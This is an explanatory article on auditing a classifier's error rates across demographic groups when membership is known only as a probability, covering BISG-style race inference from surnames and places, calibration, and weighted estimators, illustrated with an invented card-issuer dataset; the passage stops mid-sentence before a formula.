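# Measuring a classifier's error rates across demographic groups when group membership is known only as a probability

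## Comparing a classifier's errors between groups, and why group labels are missing

A classifier is a model that makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person, such as whether an applicant will default on a loan or a patient needs a scan. It can be wrong more often for one demographic group than for another. A fairness audit checks for this. The auditor takes people whose true outcomes are now known, groups them by race, sex or some other category, and calculates how often the classifier was wrong in each group.

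The sorting step requires a record of each person's group, which very often doesn't exist. Most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025). Auditors then estimate each person's probability of belonging to a group. In the United States, they usually compute it from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes one version of this practice as increasingly common among regulators and firms but still poorly understood.

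### Four outcomes and five measures

Ŷ is the classifier's prediction and Y is the ground truth, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each person falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. When a fraud detector flags an account, the result is a true positive if the account is fraudulent (Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) and a false positive if it is honest (Ŷ = 1, Y = 0). When it passes an account, the result is a false negative if the account is fraudulent (Ŷ = 0, Y = 1) and a true negative if it is honest (Ŷ = 0, Y = 0). A "positive" prediction is not necessarily good for the person. A false positive from a fraud detector hurts the customer, but where "yes" means "approve the loan", a false positive is someone who got a loan and could not repay it.

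The usual performance measures are all shares, and they differ mainly in whom they divide by.

| Measure | People counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0 | everyone with Y = 0 |
| False negative rate | Ŷ = 0 and Y = 1 | everyone with Y = 1 |
| Positive predictive value | Ŷ = 1 and Y = 1 | everyone with Ŷ = 1 |
| Selection rate | Ŷ = 1 | everyone |
| Overall error rate | Ŷ ≠ Y | everyone |

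Some auditors prefer complements of these. *Aequitas* (2018), an audit toolkit, has a false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

All five have the same shape. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, write the measure for a group a as

$$\nu(a) = \frac{E[\,I(A=a)\,h_1 h_2\,]}{E[\,I(A=a)\,h_1\,]}$$

where E is an average over the population and A is a person's group. The factor I(A = a) equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everybody else. The factor h₁ is 1 for people who belong in the denominator, and h₂ is 1 for those among them whom the measure counts. The false positive rate has h₁ = 1 − Y and h₂ = Ŷ; the selection rate has h₁ = 1, since everyone belongs in its denominator, and h₂ = Ŷ. Group membership enters only through I(A = a), so an auditor who has predictions and outcomes but no group labels lacks exactly this one factor.

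### The comparison when every label is known

An invented card issuer has 300 customers, who live in two neighbourhoods (Northside and Southside) and belong to two groups (blue and green). The issuer's classifier flags accounts as fraudulent, and an investigation later establishes which of the 300 accounts actually are. A third are fraudulent, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose for now that the issuer also knows every customer's group.

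| Neighbourhood | Group | Honest (Y = 0) | of whom flagged | Fraudulent (Y = 1) | of whom missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | blue | 80 | 24 | 40 | 8 |
| Northside | green | 20 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Southside | blue | 20 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Southside | green | 80 | 8 | 40 | 12 |
| Both | blue | 100 | 27 | 50 | 10 |
| Both | green | 100 | 13 | 50 | 15 |

The standard per-group comparison uses only the last two rows. An auditor computes each measure separately for blue and for green. The disparity is the gap between the two results, stated as a difference or a ratio. From here on, "disparity" means the difference unless a ratio is mentioned.

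| Measure | Blue | Green | Blue minus green | Blue divided by green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 27/100 = 27.0% | 13/100 = 13.0% | 14.0 points | 2.08 |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20.0% | 15/50 = 30.0% | −10.0 points | 0.67 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/67 = 59.7% | 35/48 = 72.9% | −13.2 points | 0.82 |
| Selection rate | 67/150 = 44.7% | 48/150 = 32.0% | 12.7 points | 1.40 |
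| Overall error rate | 37/150 = 24.7% | 28/150 = 18.7% | 6.0 points | 1.32 |

The classifier flags the accounts of honest blue customers about twice as often as those of honest green customers, but it misses fraud more often on green accounts. The overall error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so these differences partly cancel, and its 6-point gap is smaller than the gap for either kind.

The neighbourhood rows show where the 14-point gap comes from. Within each neighbourhood, the classifier flags honest blue customers 5 points more often than honest green ones (30 against 25 per cent in Northside, 15 against 10 in Southside). It also flags honest customers of either group 15 points more often in Northside, where most blue customers live, and that accounts for the other 9 points. An auditor who has group labels can get the right total without this breakdown, but it matters a great deal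 when the labels are missing.

The denominator of a false positive rate is easy to get wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which describes LinkedIn's auditing system, gives a formula labelled as the false positive rate that divides by everyone in the group instead of only those with Y = 0. On the invented data, this formula gives 18.0 per cent for blue (27/150) and 8.7 per cent for green (13/150). The result is a legitimate quantity, the chance that a random member of the group suffers a false positive, but it depends on the share of fraudulent accounts in the group. Adding 100 fraudulent blue accounts would lower the blue figure to 10.8 per cent (27/250), although the classifier would treat honest blue customers exactly as before.

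The choice between difference and ratio matters most when one of the rates is close to zero. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face-search software behind the Police National Database on photographs of 401 people who had stated their own ethnicity (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The false positive rate here is the share of searches for someone absent from the database that return a match above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 0.04 per cent for White subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. The Black–White difference is about 5.5 percentage points and the ratio is about 140. If the White rate had been 0.08 per cent, the ratio would have halved but the difference would barely have changed. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false positives, so the difference is zero and the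 ratio is undefined.

The choice of groups can hide large differences. In the same test, the 5.5 per cent rate for Black subjects combines a rate of 0.4 per cent for Black men with one of 9.9 per cent for Black women.

With more than two groups, the gap can be measured in several ways. Tomar subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest, leaving out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data because its rate would be too unstable.

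### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias" can mean two things in an audit. Wastvedt and colleagues use "algorithmic bias" for a difference in a classifier's performance between groups, and "statistical bias" for a systematic error in the estimate of that difference. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows, but statistical bias remains however large the sample is. Suppose an auditing method's estimate of the false positive gap approached 9 points as more customers like the 300 above were added. The true gap is 14 points, so the method's statistical bias would be 9 − 14 = −5 points.

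A biased measurement method can make a classifier with identical error rates in every group look discriminatory, and it can also miss large differences between groups.

People also dispute whether a correctly measured disparity amounts to unfairness. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, point out that calling a system biased presupposes a reference standard, which someone has to choose. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The lecture notes for *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, describe both sides. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate. Northpointe, the maker of the score, replied that the positive predictive values matched, meaning that a positive prediction was right equally often for both groups.

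A classifier can have the same error rates in two groups but a different positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are right). Suppose its false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent in each of two groups of 150 people. In the first group, 50 people are truly positive. The classifier finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the other 100, so 40 of its 60 flags are right, or 67 per cent. In the second group, only 30 people are truly positive. The classifier finds 24 of them and wrongly flags 24 of the other 120, so half of its flags are right. Error rates and predictive values can all match between groups only if the classifier is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (equal shares of truly positive people).

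*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) concludes that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves a measure of unfairness. It argues that if "bias" covered them, almost every predictive process would be biased in some way and the word would be uninformative, so the term is better kept for miscalibrated scores and badly chosen thresholds. That is a reasonable objection to treating the gap in the table above as proof of unfairness. The gap still needs to be measured accurately, because people who defend a 14-point gap and people who criticize it both need to know that it is 14 points and not 9.

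### Why the labels are missing

In consumer lending, group labels are missing mainly because Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (FDIC examination manual, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, 2024). The exceptions include information that the law requires for monitoring, which is why mortgage lenders hold such data, and tests that a lender runs on itself. Card issuers and car lenders are mostly subject to the ban, yet they must still be able to show that they do not discriminate by race (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2019).

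Small-business lenders are slowly moving toward collecting group labels. In Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect demographic data on small-business loans, partly to help enforce fair lending laws (Silver, 2026, *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB's Section 1071 Rule of 2026*). Under the final rule, covered lenders start collecting the data on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Some data will probably still be missing after that. Lenders must have reasonable procedures for getting answers, but the regulator will no longer automatically treat a low response rate as a sign that a lender discouraged applicants from answering.

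The EU's data protection regulation also restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists this constraint alongside people's reluctance to disclose such information.

Health care providers are allowed to ask patients about race and ethnicity, but their records are often incomplete. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to Census Bureau data in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*. The health record had no race or ethnicity in 19.3 per cent of cases and differed from the census in another 8.0 per cent, most often for American Indian and Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. These gaps and mismatches affected estimated group differences for all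 50 health outcomes in the study; the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders changed by 24 per cent. In England, about 15 per cent of emergency care records lack valid ethnicity information, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*.

Labels disagree partly because receptionists sometimes fill in the field by eye and forms offer different options. People also change their answers, so some of the disagreement involves no mistake. Ouyang and colleagues cite a figure of around 6 per cent for such changes between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Even a complete column of labels therefore only approximates what each person would report today.

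Online platforms can ask users which groups they belong to, but most users don't answer. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey, and in 2024 it had race and ethnicity data for about 6 per cent of its US members. Badrinarayanan and colleagues rejected auditing only these members because the people who answer are not a random sample. They also considered correcting for the selection statistically, but did not trust the result enough to base decisions on it.

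The invented card issuer shows how bad this could get. Suppose 6 per cent of the honest blue customers whom the classifier did not flag answer a survey, but only 3 per cent of those it flagged do, because being flagged annoyed them. The false positive rate among respondents is then (27 × 3) / (27 × 3 + 73 × 6), or about 16 per cent, while the true rate is 27 per cent. Every label is correct, but the estimate is statistically biased, and adding a million more customers would not fix that.

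### What the auditor has instead

Now take away the group column. The issuer still knows where its customers live, what the classifier predicted and what the investigation found.

| Neighbourhood | Honest | of whom flagged | Fraudulent | of whom missed | Share blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 29 | 50 | 11 | 80% |
| Southside | 100 | 11 | 50 | 14 | 20% |

The last column uses outside data, such as a census, to give the probability that a customer is blue based on their address: 0.8 for Northside and 0.2 for Southside. The table doesn't show which of the 29 honest Northside customers with flagged accounts are blue. The true split is 24 blue and 5 green, but 29 and 0 or 9 and 20 would fit the same totals. An auditor who has these probabilities instead of labels must work out what can be inferred about the two false positive rates, 27 and 13 per cent, and the 14-point gap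 between them.

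## Where membership probabilities come from and what they mean

The issuer's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are based only on each customer's neighbourhood. BISG also uses the customer's surname. Much of its appeal is that it needs only public census tables. US authorities relied partly on BISG in a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial over racially biased lending, as Greengard and Gelman (2023) note in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*.

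### Combining a surname with a place

Bayes' rule converts the chance of some evidence within each group into the chance of each group given the evidence. Write s for a person's surname, g for the place where they live and k for any one of the groups:

$$P(k \mid s,g) = \frac{P(k)\,P(s,g \mid k)}{\sum_{j} P(j)\,P(s,g \mid j)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to one. The term P(s,g | k) is the share of group k that has this surname and lives in this place. It is hard to estimate because the Census Bureau publishes surnames by group and places by group, but no table that combines surname, group and place.

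BISG gets around the gap by assuming that surname and place are unrelated within each group, so that P(s,g | k) = P(s | k) P(g | k). Statisticians call this conditional independence: once you know someone's group, their surname tells you nothing more about where they live. Since P(k) P(s | k) equals P(s) P(k | s), and P(s) is the same for every group and cancels, the rule becomes

$$P(k \mid s,g) = \frac{P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k)}{\sum_{j} P(j \mid s)\,P(g \mid j)}$$

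Suppose that half the people with a certain surname belong to group a and half to group b, and that 1 per cent of group a and 4 per cent of group b live in a certain place. For someone with that surname in that place, the probability of belonging to b is (0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.8.

The share of b in a place depends on the size of the group as well as on how likely its members are to live there. If members of b are four times as likely as members of a to live in a place, but b makes up only a fifth of the population, the place is half a and half b. A resident whose surname is also split evenly between a and b still has a 0.8 probability of being b, because a surname whose holders are half b is evidence for b when b is only a fifth of the population. An equivalent version of the formula multiplies P(k | s) by P(k | g) and divides by P(k), the group's share of the population.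 Without that division, the size of the group would count twice.

The card issuer's customers are half blue and half green. If 80 per cent of people with a given surname are blue, a Northside customer with that surname has a 0.94 probability of being blue. For a Southside customer with the same surname, the name and the address are equally strong evidence for opposite groups, so the probability is 0.5.

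BISG gives each person six probabilities, one for each racial or ethnic group. In made-up examples from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a person named Diaz in a Santa Monica ZIP code gets 0.81 for Hispanic, 0.13 for White and a total of about 0.06 for the other four groups. A person named Washington in a Puerto Rican ZIP code gets about 0.9 for Hispanic and 0.08 for Black, so a ZIP code where one group predominates strongly enough can outweigh the surname.

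### When surname and place are related within a group

Conditional independence almost certainly does not hold exactly. Relatives share surnames and often live near each other, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out. Broad census groups also contain smaller communities with their own names and neighbourhoods. In Greengard and Gelman's example, Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

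Suppose that ten blue and ten green customers of the issuer share a surname. If the assumption holds, eight of the blue customers live in Northside and eight of the green ones in Southside, and BISG is right to give people with this surname a 0.8 probability of being blue in Northside and 0.2 in Southside. Now suppose the ten blue customers are one extended family who all live in Southside. Eighteen customers there now have the surname and ten of them (56 per cent) are blue, but BISG still gives each of the eighteen a probability of 0.2. Across both neighbourhoods, its probabilities add up to 5.2 blue customers with this surname, when there are ten.

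Greengard and Gelman measured this effect on its own, using about 12 million Florida voters whose registrations record self-reported race. They calculated every input to BISG from the same voter file they tested it on, so the independence assumption was the only possible source of error. The statewide totals were within about 2 per cent for all six groups, but the county totals were far worse. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88 per cent of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. Yet it slightly overcounted Hispanic voters statewide, so overcounts in a few counties must have outweighed the undercounts in the rest. An auditor who checks only the statewide total could easily miss these errors.

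Their remedy is raking, an old statistical technique that repeatedly rescales a table until its totals match known figures. They rescale BISG's estimates to match the number of voters with each surname in each county, taken from voter files, and the racial make-up of the state's registered voters, taken from a survey. In a test with census-based inputs, raking reduced the mean absolute error from 10 to 4 per cent in Florida and from 7 to 3 per cent in North Carolina. A card issuer knows its customers' surnames and addresses, but it would still need the overall group shares among its customers, which are hard to get without asking people.

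### Unlisted surnames and first names

When a surname is missing from the census table, BISG estimates group membership from place alone. The latest table, released in April 2026, lists the 156,620 surnames that occurred at least 100 times in the 2020 census, which cover about 90 per cent of the population. The remaining tenth is not a random sample, as Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*. In the Florida and North Carolina voter files, 16 to 18 per cent of Asian voters and 10 to 12 per cent of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of White voters. An unlisted surname is therefore evidence about group membership that BISG does not use.

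Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) adds information from first names. It multiplies each group's term in the formula by P(f | k), the share of group k with first name f. If the person in the worked case has a first name that is twice as common in group b as in group a, the odds in favour of b rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.89. BIFSG requires a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and place are all unrelated to each other within a group. Dasanaike and Imai think this is probably false, especially among Asian Americans, whose ethnic groups have distinctive pairings of first name and surname.

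Until 2026 the Census Bureau published no racial breakdown of common first names, so analysts relied on other sources. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, a study of health insurance enrolment, used 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. The Bureau's April 2026 release includes 53,616 first names.

Dasanaike and Imai also propose a method, eBISG, for names that appear in no table. It turns each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar spelling or linguistic origin. A neural network trained on the embeddings of known names then estimates race probabilities for the rest. The most accurate version uses the full name and was trained on two million voters in four other Southern states. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2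 to 3.0 percentage points. In Florida the same error fell only from 8.1 to 5.3 points, probably because Hispanic voters are more common there than in the training states.

### Name lists in place of name tables

All these methods start from data on how names are distributed across groups. Few countries publish this data, and the US publishes it only for broad categories. ℓBISG (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) needs only a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write.

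A list alone gives poor probabilities. The language model put Lee on its list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black. ℓBISG therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters. It scores each name by its resemblance to the names on each list and clusters names with similar scores. It then compares places to work out how common each cluster is within each group.

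The issuer's two neighbourhoods are enough to show how. Suppose that 42 per cent of Northside customers and 18 per cent of Southside customers have surnames in a certain cluster. Let x be the unknown share of blue customers with such surnames, and y the share of green customers. Northside is 80 per cent blue and Southside 20 per cent, so

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.42, \qquad 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.18$$

The solution is x = 0.5 and y = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a Northside customer with a surname in this cluster then has a probability of 0.40/0.42, or 0.95, of being blue, and a Southside customer has a probability of 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. The issuer never needs to know the group of anyone with a particular surname, but it does need neighbourhoods with different group shares, because two with the same mix would give the same equation twice.

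ℓBISG also relies on a weaker form of conditional independence. Suppose that Hispanic residents of one county mostly have surnames of Mexican origin and those of another county mostly have surnames of Cuban origin. This breaks BISG's assumption. It does no harm to ℓBISG if both kinds of surname fall into the same cluster, as long as that cluster is equally common among Hispanic residents of the two counties.

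The method performed almost as well as BISG when its inventors tested it on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. The gap was small for White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida, but larger for Black and Asian voters, and for Hispanic voters in North Carolina. The larger gaps seem to be due mainly to the poor quality of the language model's lists. Only 17 per cent of Florida voters whose surnames were on its Asian list were Asian, compared with 64 per cent for a list the researchers built from census data.

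Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on a different attribute, religious sect, in Lebanon, which has not held a census since 1932. They used a register of 3.7 million voters that records each person's sect. They measured success by average precision, which reaches 1 if every member of a sect ranks above every non-member. ℓBISG did better than location alone for all seven main sects. The gain was largest for the Armenian Orthodox, from 0.48 to 0.73, and tiny for the Shia, whose towns already identify them well. Roman Catholics remained the hardest to identify, at 0.55, because they share surnames with larger Christian sects. This is a good test of the names but a generous one overall, because the researchers took each town's sect shares from the same register, and an outside auditor in Lebanon would not have those figures.

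Auditors could instead ask a language model directly for a person's likely group, as *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) does. When Chasalow and colleagues asked a model for the probability of each group given a surname, the resulting estimates of group differences were less accurate than ℓBISG's for most groups. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for most Lebanese sects.

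### Calibration and the power to separate groups

Membership probabilities are calibrated when the people given each probability belong to the group at that rate, so 80 per cent of those given a probability of 80 per cent are members. The issuer's probabilities are calibrated, because 120 of its 150 Northside customers (80 per cent) and 30 of its 150 Southside customers (20 per cent) are blue. A probability of 50 per cent for all 300 customers would also be calibrated, because half of them are blue, but it would not help tell blue customers from green ones.

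The usual measure of this second quality, the power to separate groups, is the AUC (area under the curve, or concordance statistic). It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group has a higher membership probability than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the issuer, a random blue customer has a higher probability than a random green one 64 per cent of the time and ties 32 per cent of the time, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

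The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the issuer replaced 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.99 and 0.6, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the probabilities would add up to about 239 blue customers instead of 150.

BISG's best-known AUCs come from Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, who tested it on 1.9 million members of a national health plan. Wastvedt and colleagues list the results:

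| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.95 |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.93 |
| White | 0.93 |
| Multiracial | 0.77 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.61 |

BISG separates the four largest groups well, but it is not much better than chance at identifying American Indians and Alaska Natives. Some studies, including *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, leave this group and multiracial people out of their results.

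These figures don't measure calibration. A simple check of calibration is whether the average probability matches the group's actual share. In the Florida test, BISG's average probability was 1.4 percentage points too low for White voters and 0.8 points too low for Black voters, according to Chasalow and colleagues.

Probabilities can have a low average calibration error and still be much too high near the top of the scale. The same researchers used ℓBISG to identify people of Japanese origin in the 1900 US census. The overall calibration error was only about 0.001, because almost everyone in the country had a probability near zero and was not Japanese. But of the people with a probability of around 0.97, only 73 per cent were Japanese. Similarly, in Lebanon, only 75 per cent of the voters given a probability of around 0.98 of being Armenian Orthodox actually were. Most of the others were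 Armenian Catholics and Protestants, who also have Armenian surnames.

Probabilities that are calibrated for one population may also be miscalibrated for another. Census tables describe residents, while an audit covers customers, patients or applicants. Suppose that 80 per cent of Northside's residents are blue, but blue residents are half as likely as green ones to hold the issuer's card. About 67 per cent of the issuer's Northside customers would then be blue, so a probability of 0.8 would be too high even if the census were perfectly accurate. For the same reason, probabilities that are calibrated among all customers can be miscalibrated among honest customers, the only ones used to calculate a false positive rate.

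If some people have reported their group, an auditor can adjust the probabilities to fit those reports, though the quality of the adjustment depends on the quality of the reports. The health insurance study matched its estimates to the distribution of self-reported race.

### LinkedIn's check against its own survey

LinkedIn compared several versions of BISG with the answers to its voluntary survey. It scored each version by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the version gave to the group the person reported. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 1.61 when p is 0.2, so confident mistakes raise the average most. Cross-entropy reflects calibration as well as how well the probabilities separate the groups, while the AUC reflects only separation.

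Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that adding first names to BISG made no meaningful difference. A version with first names and surnames but no location scored slightly better overall but worse for smaller racial groups. They chose the public census tables, which then had no first names. They also warn that the survey is an imperfect benchmark because its respondents selected themselves.

This looks at odds with the gains that Dasanaike and Imai found from first names, but I don't think the two results conflict much.

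The large gains were for people with unlisted surnames, about a tenth of the population. Dasanaike and Imai also found only a modest improvement for everyone else. LinkedIn used an older and smaller first-name table.

Some organisations have better evidence than names. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used self-reports for the 19 per cent of a Massachusetts insurer's members who had provided them. For the other 81 per cent, it used a version of BIFSG that also used the race recorded in the state's vaccine registry.

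### What a probability of 0.5 means

A Southside customer whose surname is 80 per cent blue has a probability of 0.5 of being blue. The 0.5 reflects the issuer's uncertainty about the customer's group and doesn't mean the customer is half blue. Of 100 such customers, about 50 would report being blue and the rest green. If the issuer learned a customer's first name, the probability might move to 0.7 or 0.2, although nothing about the customer would have changed.

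BISG treats mixed identity as a category of its own, "multiracial". Its six probabilities are the chances that a person would identify with each of six mutually exclusive groups, including this one. Someone certain to choose "multiracial" should have a probability of 1 for that category and 0 for both Black and White. Probabilities of 0.5 for Black and 0.5 for White should mean that the person would choose one or the other, but the auditor can't tell which. If a form let people tick several boxes, and the auditor estimated each box separately, a person could have a probability of 1 for both Black and White. Better probabilities cannot settle whether six exclusive categories describe people adequately.

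Estimates for a whole population can be useful even when each person's group is uncertain. California's voter file does not record race, so Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, used a version of BISG that includes first and middle names to study who elects the Los Angeles City Council. They estimate that Hispanic residents are 47 per cent of the city's population but only 33 per cent of the voters in the elections that chose the current council. They calculated the second figure by adding up the voters' probabilities of being Hispanic, without assigning any individual voter to a group, so a hundred voters with a probability of 0.5 count as 50 Hispanic voters.

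## The weighted estimator as a generalisation of the per-group comparison

Adding up membership probabilities gives the expected number of people in a group without assigning anyone to it. The weighted estimator counts a classifier's errors in the same way. Suppose the card issuer's classifier flags an honest Northside customer, who has a 0.8 probability of being blue. The auditor adds 0.8 to the blue group's counts of false positives and honest customers, and 0.2 to the green group's. Dividing each group's false positives by its honest customers gives the estimate of its false positive rate.

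### From labels to weights

When the auditor has everyone's label, the false positive rate of group b is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(b)=\frac{\sum_{i} I(A_i=b)\,(1-Y_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_{i} I(A_i=b)\,(1-Y_i)}$$

Each sum runs over everyone in the data, and i numbers the people. The factor 1 − Yᵢ drops people who are truly positive, and Ŷᵢ drops people whom the classifier did not flag. The indicator I(Aᵢ = b) drops everyone outside group b. Without labels, an auditor can calculate the first two factors but not the indicator. The weighted estimator replaces it with pᵢ(b), the probability that person i belongs to group b given their proxy variables Zᵢ:

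$$\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}_W(b)=\frac{\sum_{i} p_i(b)\,(1-Y_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_{i} p_i(b)\,(1-Y_i)}$$

Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of estimator in 2019 as an alternative to assigning each person to a single group. They used it for average outcomes, such as the share of loan applications a bank approves, not for error rates. Their printed formula mistakenly weights both groups by the probability of belonging to the first, so every gap would come out as zero.

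The 300 customers in the earlier tables are too few for a realistic audit. Suppose the issuer tests a new classifier on 2,000 honest customers, 1,000 in each neighbourhood. Northside is still 80 per cent blue and Southside 20 per cent. From here on, b stands for blue and a for green.

| Neighbourhood | Truly negative people | False positives | Probability of b | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
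| Northside | 1,000 | 180 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Southside | 1,000 | 120 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The weighted false positive rates are

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}_W(b)=\frac{0.8\times180+0.2\times120}{0.8\times1000+0.2\times1000}=\frac{168}{1000}=16.8\%$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}_W(a)=\frac{0.2\times180+0.8\times120}{0.2\times1000+0.8\times1000}=\frac{132}{1000}=13.2\%$$

and the estimated gap is 3.6 points. The true gap is unknown, because the table doesn't show how many of the false positives in each neighbourhood are blue.

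Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so the weighted counts add up to the real ones (168 + 132 = 300 false positives). The average of the group rates, weighted by group size, therefore always equals the overall rate, which is 15 per cent here.

This gives auditors an easy check on their data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn now runs weighted audits. One audit compared the quality of the recommendations each group received. Every group scored less than 80 per cent of the overall figure, which is impossible if both sets of figures describe the same people. The engineers concluded that the two sets described different populations. The most likely reason was that the audit had to leave out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws.

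### The general form

The same substitution works for any measure that fits the ratio form of Wastvedt and colleagues, in which h₁ picks out the people who belong in the denominator and h₂ picks out those among them whom the measure counts. The weighted version is

$$\hat\nu_W(a)=\frac{\sum_i p_i(a)\,h_{1i}\,h_{2i}}{\sum_i p_i(a)\,h_{1i}}$$

where h₁ᵢ and h₂ᵢ are the values of the two factors for person i.

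The next table shows h₁ and h₂ for the main measures and the results of applying the formula to the original 300 customers, whose true groups are in the first set of tables. Gaps are blue minus green, in percentage points.

| Measure | h₁ | h₂ | Blue, weighted | Green, weighted | Weighted gap | Gap with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1 − Y | Ŷ | 25.4% | 14.6% | 10.8 | 14.0 |
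| False negative rate | Y | 1 − Ŷ | 23.2% | 26.8% | −3.6 | −10.0 |
| Positive predictive value | Ŷ | Y | 60.2% | 71.5% | −11.3 | −13.2 |
| Negative predictive value | 1 − Ŷ | 1 − Y | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Selection rate | 1 | Ŷ | 42.5% | 34.1% | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| Overall error rate | 1 | 1 if Ŷ ≠ Y, otherwise 0 | 24.7% | 18.7% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The negative predictive value, which is new here, is the share of unflagged accounts that really are honest.

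The classifier flagged 68 accounts in Northside and 47 in Southside. Weighting these counts by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 63.8 blue flags. The classifier was right about 39 of the flagged Northside accounts and 36 of the Southside ones, and the same weights give 38.4 correct blue flags. The positive predictive value for blue is therefore 38.4/63.8, or 60.2 per cent.

Five of the six weighted gaps are too small and the sixth is exactly right. Whether a gap is too small depends on how the classifier's results differ between blue and green customers in the same neighbourhood, as the next section explains.

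The two predictive values also require the membership probabilities to be right among the people in the denominator. For a positive predictive value, these are the flagged customers, and a different classifier flags different people. Of the 68 flagged Northside customers, 56 are blue, so the right probability for them is 0.82, not 0.8. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, warn that probabilities can therefore be well calibrated for one classifier and poorly calibrated for another.

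### From perfect information to none

If every membership probability is 0 or 1, pᵢ(b) equals the indicator I(Aᵢ = b) and the weighted estimator is the standard comparison. The formula also works when only some customers have reported their group. Those customers get a 0 or a 1, and the others keep the probability estimated from their name and address. LinkedIn combines its survey answers with BISG in roughly this way, although it first adds noise to the answers to protect members' privacy.

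At the opposite extreme, everyone has the same probability c of belonging to the group. The c then cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_i c\,h_1h_2}{\sum_i c\,h_1}=\frac{\sum_i h_1h_2}{\sum_i h_1}$$

What remains is the overall rate, and it is the same for every group, so the gap is always zero.

Real probabilities lie between these extremes. The next table keeps the 180 and 120 false positives from the running example and changes only the make-up of the neighbourhoods.

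| Share of b in Northside | Share of b in Southside | Weighted rate for b | Weighted rate for a | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 6.0 points |
| 80% | 20% | 16.8% | 13.2% | 3.6 points |
| 60% | 40% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0 points |

Elzayn and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for this pattern. Among truly negative people, the weighted gap between two groups is

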